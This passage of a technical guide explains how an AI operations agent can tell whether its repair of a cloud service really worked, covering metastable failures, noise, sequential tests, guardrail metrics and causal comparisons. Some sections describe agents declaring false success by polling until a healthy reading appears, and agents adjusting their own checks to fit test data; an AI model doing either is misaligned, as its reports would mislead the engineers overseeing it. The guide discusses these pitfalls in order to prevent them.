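| 4 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | +4 |

The service has the right number of servers after one minute, but the agent doesn't know this yet and adds four more. It then removes too many for the same reason. By minute 6 the service is back where it started, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the first error overshoot and the repeated swings oscillation. If the readings were two minutes old, the swings would grow with every cycle.

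If the agent had acted only every two minutes, it would have stopped at ten servers, because its second reading would have included the effect of its first action. It could also have taken smaller steps, such as correcting a quarter of the apparent shortage each minute, and would then have approached ten servers without passing it, ignoring rounding. Both methods are slower when the first action really was too small.

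Kubernaut also gives metrics longer to respond by delaying the next attempt after repeated "Inconclusive" outcomes. The delay starts at one minute and doubles each time, up to a maximum of ten minutes, in addition to the time each assessment takes.

### When waiting does not help

Some systems stay overloaded even after the agent has removed the cause. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this a metastable failure and described it in general terms. It begins when a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity, briefly overloads a system that is busy but keeping up with its load. A feedback loop then keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone, and its goodput remains very low.

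Retries are the most common cause of such a loop. When a request takes too long, the client sends it again. The repeated requests add to the load, so more requests take too long and clients repeat those too. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and found that retries had sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

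Huang and colleagues also reproduced the effect with a database running on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for each request and retried it up to four times. The experimenters cut the main server's processor capacity for about ten seconds and then restored it.

| Cut in capacity | Duration | Normal load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 requests/s | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 requests/s | Did not recover |
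| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 requests/s | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | about 4,200 requests/s | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients sent up to about 20,000 requests a second while the database completed only about 600, and this continued until the run ended at 500 seconds. If an agent had restored the processor capacity, a state readback would have confirmed the change, but the agent could have watched the metrics for the rest of the run without seeing a recovery.

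An agent can use the queue calculation to recognise this situation. The backlog shrinks only if μ is greater than λ, where λ includes retries. If the queue is still not shrinking after the trigger has gone, waiting longer is unlikely to help.

The agent then has to break the feedback loop. Huang and colleagues give a threshold for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone:

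C_stable = C_norm / (w_L × w_C)

Here C_norm is the system's normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can reduce the capacity. If clients retry a request at most twice, each request can become three, so w_L is 3. If the overload doesn't reduce capacity, w_C is 1. A service that can handle 9,000 requests a second is then safe below 3,000. The agent can reduce the load below this threshold, or raise the threshold by adding servers or allowing fewer retries. Operators reduced the load, often by rejecting requests, in more than half of the incidents.

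Rejecting requests also makes the usual SLI misleading. If the agent turns away half of the traffic to save the service, at least half of requests fail, and a simple check would count the action as a failure. Until it has readmitted all the traffic, the agent should instead watch goodput, the queue and the latency of accepted requests.

Lower load does not prove that a service has recovered, however. Huang and colleagues report that a load test at Twitter pushed a core service into a metastable failure. Long queues filled its memory, so its programs spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory they no longer needed). This slowed their work and kept the queues long. Operators reduced the load in stages to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling. The service stayed below its SLO until they restarted it.

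It can be hard to tell a metastable failure from a very slow recovery. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues deleted the most popular items from a cache, which overloaded the database behind it. The cache should eventually refill, because each successful request adds an item, but they counted a system as failed if it had not recovered within an hour, since an outage that long would be catastrophic for a company. An agent also needs a deadline to stop waiting, even if the system might eventually recover.

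AI agents have so far struggled to explain these failures. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that repair cloud systems, includes them. In one problem, a hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second. It waits only 50 milliseconds for each internal call and retries it up to 30 times, so one call can become 31. A short burst of processor load then triggers the collapse. The benchmark keeps monitoring the system after the agent's repair to check whether the recovery lasts. The agents, which used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reliably found the problem inside the application, but none also identified the resource shortage that interacted with it, though newer models may do better.

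*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and emulated services to predict, before an incident, when a service is vulnerable to such failures. An agent with this prediction would know at what load to stop expecting the service to recover by itself. However, somebody has to build the model first and keep it up to date as the service changes.

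### Choosing how long to wait

A team can base the wait on how long the metric took to respond to past successful repairs. Suppose that half of all successful pool enlargements brought checkout errors below 1% within three minutes, and 95% did so within eight. An agent that waited three minutes would reject half of its good repairs. Waiting eight minutes would reduce that to one in 20, but each failed repair would go undetected for five more minutes, during which another 1,500 requests would fail.

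If 80% of repairs work, the longer wait adds an average of 0.2 × 1,500 = 300 failed requests per repair. A false failure causes 900 failed requests in the earlier example, so the longer wait also prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.45 × 900 = 324. The longer wait is therefore only slightly better, and the shorter one would be better if fewer than about 79% of repairs worked.

This method needs records of similar repairs, which a team won't have for a rare action. The records may also be biased. If the agent has been undoing repairs after three minutes, the team never learns that some of them would have worked after six. To get unbiased times, the agent has to leave some apparently failed repairs in place for longer, which risks longer outages.

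An early indicator, a metric that responds before the SLI does, can shorten the wait. Examples are queue length and memory growth. The team should first test the indicator against the later outcome. Suppose that after each of 40 past repairs to the checkout service, the number of requests waiting for a connection fell to zero within a minute. An hour later, checkout errors were below 1% in 34 of these cases. The indicator was right 85% of the time, below the 91% that would justify closing the incident. The agent could still use it as a reason to leave the repair in place and keep watching.

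To test an early indicator, a team has to collect the later outcomes even for incidents that seem to be over. It also has to repeat the test when the system changes. For example, if the checkout service starts using a new payment provider, the number of free connections may become a less reliable sign of whether customers can pay.

For faults that return slowly, the agent can close the incident provisionally and schedule a second check based on the fault's history. With the seven-hour leak, the agent could measure memory growth after one hour and check the program again after eight. The second check takes little effort, but someone has to remain responsible for the incident until it runs. Engineers may also release new versions in the meantime, which would make it harder to tell from the later readings whether the repair worked.

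A team that does not schedule a second check can still learn from a recurrence, but only after users have had a second outage. When a fault returns, Kubernaut looks up earlier repairs of the same program and compares the program's current configuration with the one the last repair left. If they match, the language model has evidence that the fault came back without any change in the configuration.

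## How can the agent tell an improvement from noise?

Even after every delay has passed, a metric fluctuates when the system hasn't changed. The checkout service normally handles 3,000 requests a minute, and on average three of them fail. By chance, about one normal minute in 20 has no failures and about one in 12 has six or more. An agent that compared one minute before its change with one minute after could wrongly conclude that the change had eliminated the errors or doubled them.

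### Why readings vary when nothing has changed

Readings vary more when fewer requests lie behind them. If each request fails independently with probability p, the error rate measured over n requests has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of

√[p(1 − p) / n].

With a true rate of 2%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.26 percentage points for 3,000 requests and 1.4 points for 100. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks that Meta runs on every release. Some of these checks covered so few servers that their results crossed the limits at random, so Meta's engineers can turn off a check at release stages with too little data. Google's *Canarying Releases* also warns that a handful of requests gives no useful signal if a service's requests are diverse.

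Failures also come in bursts. If each dropped database connection makes ten requests fail at once, 30 failures come from only three separate events. The error rate then varies about as much as it would with independent failures and a tenth of the requests.

Successive readings tend to resemble each other, because a traffic spike or a slow database usually lasts several minutes. Suppose the correlation between one reading and the next is ρ, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further step. Then n readings carry about as much information about the average as

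n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 30 one-minute readings are worth ten. Averaging makes the correlation stronger, since two five-minute averages taken a minute apart share four minutes of data.

High percentiles are especially unstable. The 99th percentile of latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. One copy of the checkout service handles about 300 requests a minute, so its 99th percentile for any one minute depends on the three or four slowest. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from the latency of the seventh-slowest request to that of the slowest, or higher. The agent gets a steadier number by combining the requests of all ten copies, or by measuring the share of requests that take longer than a fixed limit such as 500 ms.

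### How many requests the agent needs

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, a paper on experiments at Spotify, gives the standard formula for the sample size. For a change in error rate from p₁ to p₂, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of requests needed before the action, and again after it. The usual choice is a two-sided significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, which makes z₁ 1.96. The usual power is 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which makes z₂ 0.84. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests.

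| Change in error rate | Requests in each period | Time at 3,000 a minute | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0.1% | about 75 | 1.5 seconds | 1.2 hours |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 46 seconds | 39 hours |
| 2% to 1.5% | about 10,800 | 3.6 minutes | 7.5 days |

On a busy service, an agent can detect a complete recovery from a severe fault almost at once. Small improvements are much harder to confirm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it.

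To show that the error rate is now acceptable, not just lower, the agent has to estimate an upper bound for it. If none of n requests has failed, the agent can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate is below 3/n. This is because at a true rate of p, the chance of seeing n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, the agent needs about 3,000 requests without an error, which takes one minute at 50 requests a second and 50 hours at one a minute. If one request fails, the agent needs about 4,700 requests in total to make the same claim.

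Even a healthy checkout service would pass this test only 5% of the time, because its normal error rate is 0.1% and the test requires 3,000 requests without a failure. To claim that the rate is below 1%, the agent needs only 300 requests without a failure, and a healthy service would meet that requirement 74% of the time. The limit should therefore be well above the normal rate.

Small samples also mislead people who evaluate agents and their checks. Bilal and colleagues give an example in which a system wrongly rolls back two of 20 healthy releases, a false-rollback rate of 10%. They recommend reporting such rates with an interval, which here runs from about 1% to 32%. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) tested whether access to reports on past incidents improved an agent's repairs. In one scenario, the result was close to statistically significant, with a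 test statistic of 1.82 where about 2 is needed, but a rerun with 40 trials showed that it was noise.

### Polling until the metric looks healthy

Suppose a service gets 80 requests a minute and 2% of them fail. The agent makes a repair that does nothing, then reads the error count every minute and stops at the first minute without a failure. Such minutes make up 20% of the total, because 0.98⁸⁰ is about 0.2. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one healthy reading in ten polls is

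1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

So the agent would declare success 89% of the time even though nothing had changed, and it could cite a real reading of 0% in its report.

Requiring several healthy readings in a row helps a great deal if the readings are independent, but less if they are correlated. In the last column of the table, 20% of readings still look healthy, but after one healthy reading, the next also looks healthy 60% of the time.

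| Rule for declaring success within ten polls | False success, independent readings | False success, correlated readings |
|---|---|---|
| One healthy reading | 89% | 69% |
| Two in a row | 27% | 45% |
| Three in a row | 5% | 26% |

When readings are correlated, a rule of three in a row is wrong about five times as often as a calculation that assumes independent readings suggests. The agent can reduce the correlation by leaving more time between readings. It can also fix one observation window in advance, count all the requests in it, and judge the total once.

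The rule can also delay confirmation of a good repair. If the repair lowers this service's error rate to 0.1%, 92% of minutes have no failures, and the first three are all free of failures 79% of the time. In the other cases, the agent has to start counting again because of a failure that happened by chance.

Checking accumulating data repeatedly gives fewer false alarms than checking each minute's data separately, because every check includes the earlier data. Even then, an ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 11% of the time over three evenly spaced checks, and about 19% over ten. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, suggests starting with a three-hour comparison and one evaluation an hour. An agent can read its metrics every few seconds, so it can check far more often.

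Language models may also be poor judges of how many readings they need. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory task with 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or repeat an earlier one, and at the end the model named the best candidate. On an artificial data set, simple scripted strategies used 24% to 38% of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often picked a winner after a single reading. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%. They still used at least half of their measurements on repeats when the readings had no noise. All five models chose a worse candidate than the scripts did.

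Giving the models a running summary of the readings, with averages and standard errors, changed the three heavy repeaters' behaviour by at most five percentage points. The models worked on proteins rather than servers and had no tools, so an operations agent that can run statistical code may do better. Until there is evidence that it does, a team would be safer setting the number of readings in the checker's code than letting the model choose it.

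### Tests that allow continuous checking

A sequential test remains valid however often the agent looks at the data. One simple kind keeps a running score that compares two explanations. For the checkout service, the first is that the fault remains and 1% of requests fail. The second is that the service has recovered and 0.1% fail. The score starts at 1, and each request multiplies it by the probability of its result under the second explanation divided by the probability under the first:

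- a successful request multiplies the score by 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.009;
- a failed request multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or 0.1.

The agent declares success if the score reaches 1/α, where α is the highest chance of a false success it will accept. With α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the true error rate is 1% or higher, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the agent checks it after every request for a year. This guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes as a basis for continuously monitoring automated risk decisions.

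Without any failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 requests, and each failure adds about 254 requests to that. A recovered checkout service would need around 445 requests on average, which takes nine seconds. The rule of three needs 300 requests without a failure to support the same claim, but it is valid only if the agent checks once, after a number of requests chosen in advance. To detect an error rate above normal, the agent can run a second score with the two explanations swapped. If neither score has reached 20 by the deadline, the verdict is inconclusive.

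The calculation assumes that requests fail independently. Suppose that 1% still fail, but in bursts of ten. Bursts then occur once every 1,000 requests on average, and the chance that the first 332 requests contain none is about 72%, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds. To avoid this, the agent can count each burst as one event and set its limit in bursts per hour, or it can observe for much longer than the usual gap between bursts.

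### Sequential tests at Netflix

Engineers at Netflix used to evaluate new releases with tests designed to run once, but often ran them repeatedly to find problems early. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated this habit. They generated 100 pairs of data streams with no difference between them, and tested after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 readings per stream. Two common tests, each set to a 5% error rate, raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while their sequential test raised none.

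Their test compares whole distributions because an average can hide a serious problem. The mean time for a video to start could stay the same while more viewers face very long waits. After n readings, the test draws a band around the measured distribution with a half-width of

ε = 0.85 × √{[log log(en) + 0.8 log(1612/α)] / n}

where log is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. With probability at least 1 − α, the true distribution stays inside the band at every n. To compare two versions, the test gives each a band with α/2 in place of α, and reports a difference when the bands separate at any point.

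Continuous checking requires a wider band. With α = 5% and 3,000 readings from each version, the share of requests that finish within a given time has to differ by about 10.3 percentage points for the sequential test to detect a change. The same method designed for a single look would need about 5.4 points. After 30,000 readings, the sequential test can detect a difference of about 3.3 points. It works well for large changes in latency, but it would take far longer than a test built for error rates to confirm a fall in errors from 2% to 1%.

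In one real release, the test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. Their method assumes that readings are independent. For counts such as successful starts, it also assumes that the pattern of time between events stays the same, which is reasonable over a few seconds but doubtful over hours.

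Netflix used these tests to detect harm, so it started by assuming that the new version was no worse. An agent checking a repair should instead start by assuming that the fault is still there. Netflix also compared two groups of users at the same time, whereas an agent often has only the readings from before its action to compare against.

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, extended continuous checking to effects that take time to appear, such as crashes from a memory leak. Their method assigns devices to the old or new version at random, and treats this assignment as the only source of chance. Changes in traffic or differences between devices therefore don't invalidate it. For each version, it estimates how many devices would have crashed by now if all of them had run that version. The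 margin of error for each estimate is

b(V; α) = √{[(Vη² + 1) / η²] × log[(Vη² + 1) / α²]}

where V is the estimated variance accumulated so far and η is a constant chosen in advance. For a comparison of two versions, each margin uses α/2 and the method adds them together.

Suppose half the devices run each version, and 100 have crashed on the old version and 180 on the new one. Doubling these counts gives estimates of 200 and 360, a difference of 160. Because the split is even, V equals the estimate for each version. If α is 5% and η² is 0.01, the combined margin is about 114, so the difference lies between 46 and 274 and the new version is worse.

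The interval contained the true difference at every moment in 99% of 200 simulated assignments, compared with a target of 95%. In a real Netflix release, the method detected an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately. Lindon and Kallus stress that such a result describes only what has happened so far. In their simulation, the new version looked better early on because its results arrived sooner, but the old version overtook it later. The method also needs random assignment, so an agent that changes every copy of a service at once can't use it.

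### Watching for a small, lasting change

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects a small but lasting change by adding up deviations that are too small to matter individually. For a count of failures x each minute, the agent updates

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count the agent wants to detect. The checkout service normally has three failures a minute, so k might be 6 and h might be 10. Suppose the counts after a repair are 3, 2, 9, 8, 10, 7 and 9. The sum stays at 0 for two minutes and then rises to 3, 5, 9, 10 and 13, which triggers an alarm in the seventh minute. None of these counts comes near the service's limit of 30 failures a minute.

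A CUSUM suits the period after an incident has closed, when the agent is checking whether the fault is slowly returning. Unlike the sequential tests above, it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Teams therefore choose h based on how often they can tolerate one. Correlated readings make false alarms more frequent.

### Why "no significant worsening" does not show safety

A common way to check a guardrail metric is to test whether it has worsened and accept the repair if the result is not statistically significant. With little data, such a test will rarely detect even serious harm. In the extreme case of no data, *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a system for releasing new versions of safety-critical embodied agents such as robots, has an automated test that requires it to promote a version that received no traffic during its trial.

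A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first states a margin, which *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) defines as the amount of deterioration it will tolerate in a guardrail metric. The test then assumes that the metric has worsened by that amount, and the repair passes only if the data contradict this. In practice, the agent calculates an upper limit for the worsening,

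measured worsening + 1.645 × standard error,

and accepts the repair if this limit is below the margin. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence.

Suppose 3% of checkout requests took longer than 500 ms before the repair, and the team will tolerate an increase of one percentage point.

| Requests in each period | Slow requests after the repair | Significant worsening? | Upper limit for the worsening | Verdict with a margin of 1 point |
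|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | No | 5.2 points | Inconclusive |
| 30,000 | 3.3% | Yes | 0.5 points | Acceptable |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | Yes | 2.3 points | Harmful |

The usual test would accept the first repair, although the share of slow requests may have more than doubled. It would reject the second over a difference the team considers too small to matter. In the third case, the worsening is more than one point even at its lower limit.

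If the repair has no effect on latency, the agent needs about 3,600 requests before and after it for an 80% chance of passing this test. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. The team should set the margin before the repair, along with the rest of the plan. For continuous checking, Lindon and colleagues propose a similar rule that stops the test once the data rule out any difference as large as a stated tolerance.

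### Many metrics, many false alarms

Each additional guardrail metric is another opportunity for a false alarm. If m independent metrics are all unchanged and the agent tests each at the level α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If an agent tests 20 independent guardrail metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An agent that undoes its repair whenever any guardrail raises an alarm would therefore reverse almost two-thirds of harmless repairs. The real figure is somewhat lower because metrics tend to move together.

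The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of metrics. Each of the 20 metrics then has to be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. At this stricter level, detecting a change in the error rate between 1% and 2% would take about 4,400 requests in each period instead of 2,300.

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with α/20, the next with α/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It would suit an agent that lists suspicious metrics for an engineer to examine, but it gives weaker protection when one alarm is enough to make the agent reverse a repair.

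How the agent should correct α depends on how it uses the test results. Schultzberg points out that if every guardrail must pass a non-inferiority test before a change goes ahead, α needs no correction for the guardrails. Adding more of them may block more good changes, but it can't make a wrong approval more likely. In an experiment with ten such guardrails and two success metrics, only one of which has to improve, the team divides α by two rather than by 12. If an alarm on any metric is enough to abort the change, α has to be corrected for all the metrics.

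When a change must pass many guardrails, it is likely to fail at least one even if it is harmless, unless each test has high statistical power. If 20 independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when nothing is wrong, all 20 pass only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each needs a power of about 99%, which takes roughly 2.5 times as many requests. A short list of guardrails avoids much of this increase, and Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics to evaluate a release.

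### Testing the check itself

Formulas for false alarms assume kinds of independence that real metrics often lack, so a team should also measure how its check behaves on past data. Engineers at Meta can replay a proposed check on 30 days of readings, including ordinary days and known incidents, to see how many false alarms it would have raised and how many real problems it would have caught. Together with better default settings and other improvements, this reduced the false positive rate across Meta's checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. KL and colleagues found that most engineers never changed the default check, which made improvements to the defaults especially valuable. Loosening a check also reduces false alarms, so a team has to track missed problems too.

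Each time an agent revises its own check, it also risks adopting a bad rule that looks good. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied this with an AI analyst that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive changes to the analyst. When every change took effect without a check, the rate of false launches reached 18.3%, against a target of 5%.

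The method runs each proposed version of the analysis on newly simulated data in which the feature has no benefit. It accepts a version only if an upper confidence limit on its rate of false launches is below about 4.5%. The required confidence rises with each proposal, which keeps the risk of ever accepting a bad version below 0.5%. With this method, the false-launch rate was at most 4.4%, and the analyst kept 96% of the power of the best valid versions.

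A team can test a repair check on recordings of incidents from before anyone fixed the fault, because any verdict of success on them is false. The team needs new recordings for each revision of the check, since an agent that has seen the old ones can adjust the check to fit them.

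## How can the agent know that its action caused the recovery?

Even if a statistical test shows that the checkout service's error rate really fell after the agent enlarged the connection pool, something else that changed in the same few minutes may have caused the fall. To rule that out, the agent has to estimate what the error rate would have been if the agent had done nothing, which statisticians call the counterfactual.

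### Other reasons for a recovery

A service can recover for reasons other than the agent's action. The fault may have passed, as when an outside payment provider comes back. Traffic may have fallen, since an overloaded service often recovers once the lunchtime rush ends. An autoscaler (a program that adds and removes servers as load changes) may have added copies of the service while the agent was restarting the old ones. An engineer or another agent may have rolled back a release. Such coincidences are common because people and programs respond to the same bad metrics at about the same time.

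The agent can rule out some other explanations with simple checks. It can read the logs of other changes made during the incident. It can also check the timing, because an improvement that began before the new setting took effect must have started for another reason. Finally, it can check the steps between the action and the recovery. If a small connection pool was causing the errors, requests should stop waiting for a connection before the errors fall. If the errors fall while requests are still waiting, the pool probably wasn't the cause.

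How much a recovery proves also depends on how often such faults pass by themselves. Let a be the probability, before the action, that the repair is an effective one, and let s be the share of these faults that end within the observation window without any repair. If an effective repair always leads to a recovery, the probability that the repair was effective, given a recovery, is

a / [a + (1 − a) × s].

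Suppose the probability that the action would fix the fault, a, is 50% before the agent acts. If 5% of such faults pass by themselves (s = 5%), a recovery raises the probability that the action worked to 95%. If 60% do, it rises only to 63%. A team can estimate s from incidents that ended before anyone acted.

### Regression to the mean

A metric can also improve after an action when there was no fault at all. Suppose that a service's latency averages 200 ms with a standard deviation of 40 ms, and that the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.5. The agent sees a reading of 320 ms and restarts a program that has nothing to do with latency. After a reading x, the expected next reading is

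μ + ρ(x − μ) = 200 + 0.5 × (320 − 200) = 260 ms,

where μ is the average and ρ the correlation. Latency therefore falls by 60 ms on average, with or without the restart. This is regression to the mean: an extreme reading owes part of its size to chance, and the next reading probably won't have the same luck.

If latency follows a normal distribution with a mean of 260 ms and a standard deviation of about 35 ms, the next reading falls below 320 ms about 96% of the time, so a useless action would seem to help almost every time. With one reading a minute, latency exceeds 320 ms by chance about twice a day, and an agent that watches 50 such metrics would see about 100 of these readings a day.

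The agent should therefore leave the reading that triggered its action out of the baseline, or compare the result with 260 ms instead of 320. If there is time, it can also watch for a few minutes before acting. If the high reading was a chance fluctuation, readings should fall to about 215 ms after three minutes. If a fault has raised the average itself to 320 ms, they will stay near 320, and regression to the mean no longer explains a later fall.

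### Leaving some servers unchanged

The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the action is to leave part of the system unchanged. The agent could enlarge the pool on five of the ten copies of the checkout service, chosen at random, and keep the other five as a control group. A recovery at the payment provider or a drop in traffic would affect both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the larger pool had an effect.

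Comparing a changed group with a control group works only if both receive similar requests, the change in one doesn't affect the other, and the change is the only difference between them. A restart can easily break the last condition, because copies that restart to load a new setting also empty their memory and drop stuck requests. According to besthub.dev, the Chinese search company Baidu uses data from past changes to model how metrics behave after a restart, so that its release checks can separate the effect of the restart from that of the change. An agent without such a model can also restart the control group with the old setting.

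During an incident, requests keep failing on the copies of the service that the agent leaves unfixed as a control group. If 10% of requests are failing, leaving five copies unfixed for two minutes results in about 300 failed requests, and leaving two unfixed results in about 120. For a severe fault, that is usually enough data. The agent can't justify a control group if each minute does irreversible harm, such as corrupting customers' records. It also can't create one if the service has a single database or the setting applies everywhere at once.

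### Difference-in-differences

The two groups seldom start out identical. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing how much each group changed:

effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the control group).

Suppose the agent has changed half of the servers during an incident, with these error rates:

| Servers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 4.0% | 1.5% | −2.5 points |
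| Untouched | 3.8% | 2.8% | −1.0 point |

The change reduced the error rate by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. An agent that looked only at the changed servers would claim a reduction of 2.5 points, but the rate also fell by one point on the servers it hadn't touched. If each half handles 1,500 requests a minute, each period lasts ten minutes and requests fail independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 2 points. So the change helped, and the agent should extend it to the other servers. Their error rate would then fall to about 1.3%, which is still above the shop's limit of 1%, so the incident has to stay open.

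The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the action. tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of an AI feature launched in California but not in Texas, which can be compared this way only if the two markets moved alike before the launch. The assumption often fails in incidents because agents tend to repair the worst servers first. Those servers probably looked worst partly by chance and partly because of a fault, so they would improve more than the others even without the repair (regression to the mean), and the calculation counts that extra improvement as an effect of the repair. The agent can avoid this by choosing at random which servers to repair first.

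Microsoft checks its experiments for existing differences with a retrospective A/A analysis, which compares the same two groups over a period before the experiment began. An agent could do the same with yesterday's metrics, but the check can't detect a difference that arises only during the incident. Such differences arise constantly in mobile networks, because radio conditions vary between sites. *RANalyzer* (2026), which describes a system for testing mobile-network software, warns that difference-in-differences would attribute those variations to the software. The system uses measurements of the surroundings instead of a control group.

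### When the servers share a database

A shared database can make the comparison overstate or understate the effect of a change. Suppose the changed servers use their larger pools to take connections that the untouched servers needed. Errors fall from 4.0% to 1.5% on the changed half and rise from 3.8% to 6.3% on the other half. Difference-in-differences gives a reduction of five percentage points. But if both halves receive equal traffic, 3.9% of all requests fail both before and after the change. The agent has only moved the failures to other customers, and extending the change to every server would remove the apparent gain.

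The opposite error occurs if the change reduces the load on the database. If the agent turns off a slow query on half of the servers, the database responds faster to all of them, so the untouched servers improve too. In the earlier table, the true effect on the changed servers could then be the full 2.5 points, and subtracting the control group's improvement would understate it. The agent can't tell from the error rates alone whether the untouched servers improved because of the repair or because traffic fell, so it needs other evidence, such as the number of queries the database received.

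Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the groups still affect each other. The agent can use servers with a separate database as the control group, perhaps in another region. But regions differ in their customers and busy hours, which makes parallel trends less likely. With any control group, the agent should also check the error rate of the whole service.

### Forecasting what would have happened

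If the agent has to change every server at once, it can use other data to forecast what the metric would have been without the action. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen et al., 2015) presents a method for this as a generalisation of difference-in-differences, and Google distributes it as a software package called CausalImpact. The model learns from the period before the action how the metric usually behaves and how it moves with other series that the action can't affect. It then forecasts the metric for the period after the action, and the estimated effect is the difference between the observed and forecast values.

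As a simplified example, suppose that checkout latency has for weeks been about 40 ms plus 1.5 times the latency of the shop's search pages, because both rise with traffic. The agent changes a checkout setting at the end of the evening peak. Search latency falls from 200 to 160 ms, so checkout latency should fall from 340 to 280 ms even without the change. It actually falls to 250 ms, so the change accounts for about 30 ms of the 90 ms drop.

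Google lists two strong assumptions. The action must not have affected the control series, and the relation between those series and the metric must stay the same after the action. In the example, the first fails if search and checkout share a database, and the second fails if the incident has sent customers from checkout back to the search pages.

The method suits routine changes to a working system better than emergency repairs. A model trained on healthy weeks forecasts a healthy service, but to judge a repair, the agent needs to know what would have happened if the fault had continued unrepaired. An incident that has lasted ten minutes offers little data on that. For a repair, the most useful control series come from systems affected by the same outside fault. If another shop that uses the same payment provider recovered in the same minute, the cause was probably the provider's recovery,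 not the agent's larger pool.

### Undoing the change

The agent can also test its repair after the incident by undoing it. If the fault returns, then goes away again when the agent reapplies the change, coincidence is very unlikely. Suppose the fault starts or stops by itself in 5% of two-minute windows. If these events are independent, the chance that it would stop, return and stop again, each time within two minutes of the agent's matching change, is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000.

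A reversal test risks a second outage, so the agent should limit it to a small part of the system. If the fault returned on one of the ten checkout copies, about 30 requests a minute would fail, and the agent would detect the fault almost at once.

The test also requires an action that the agent can undo, and an agent can't undo a restart or restore the old entries to a cache it has emptied. The conditions that caused the fault must also still exist. If a burst of traffic caused the fault and has passed, the service may run well with either pool size until the next burst. This is especially likely after a metastable failure, where a system can be stable or stuck under the same load. A fault that doesn't return is therefore much weaker evidence than one that does.

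### How Baidu and Netflix compare servers

*Rapid and Robust Impact Assessment of Software Changes in Large Internet-based Services* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) presents FUNNEL, a tool that checks what each software change did at Baidu, which was making more than 10,000 changes a day. FUNNEL lists the metrics that a change could affect and looks for lasting shifts in them. It then applies difference-in-differences, comparing the shift on the changed servers with the shift on untouched servers running the same program. If Baidu has changed every server, FUNNEL uses the same hours on earlier days as the control. This accounts for daily traffic patterns but not for an unusual event that coincides with the change, such as a network failure.

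The researchers tested FUNNEL on 144 changes, half of which had affected a metric. Operators labelled 9,982 combinations of change, component and metric by hand. The journal version, *FUNNEL* (2018), reports accuracy above 99.7%, but accuracy is a weak measure when real effects are rare. In a later deployment, FUNNEL examined about 2.26 million metrics and found 10,249 shifts, or fewer than one in 200. If those counts are about right, a tool that never reported anything would also have been more than 99% accurate. The 98.21% precision in that deployment is more informative because it means nearly all of the reported shifts were real effects of the change, although it doesn't show how many effects FUNNEL missed.

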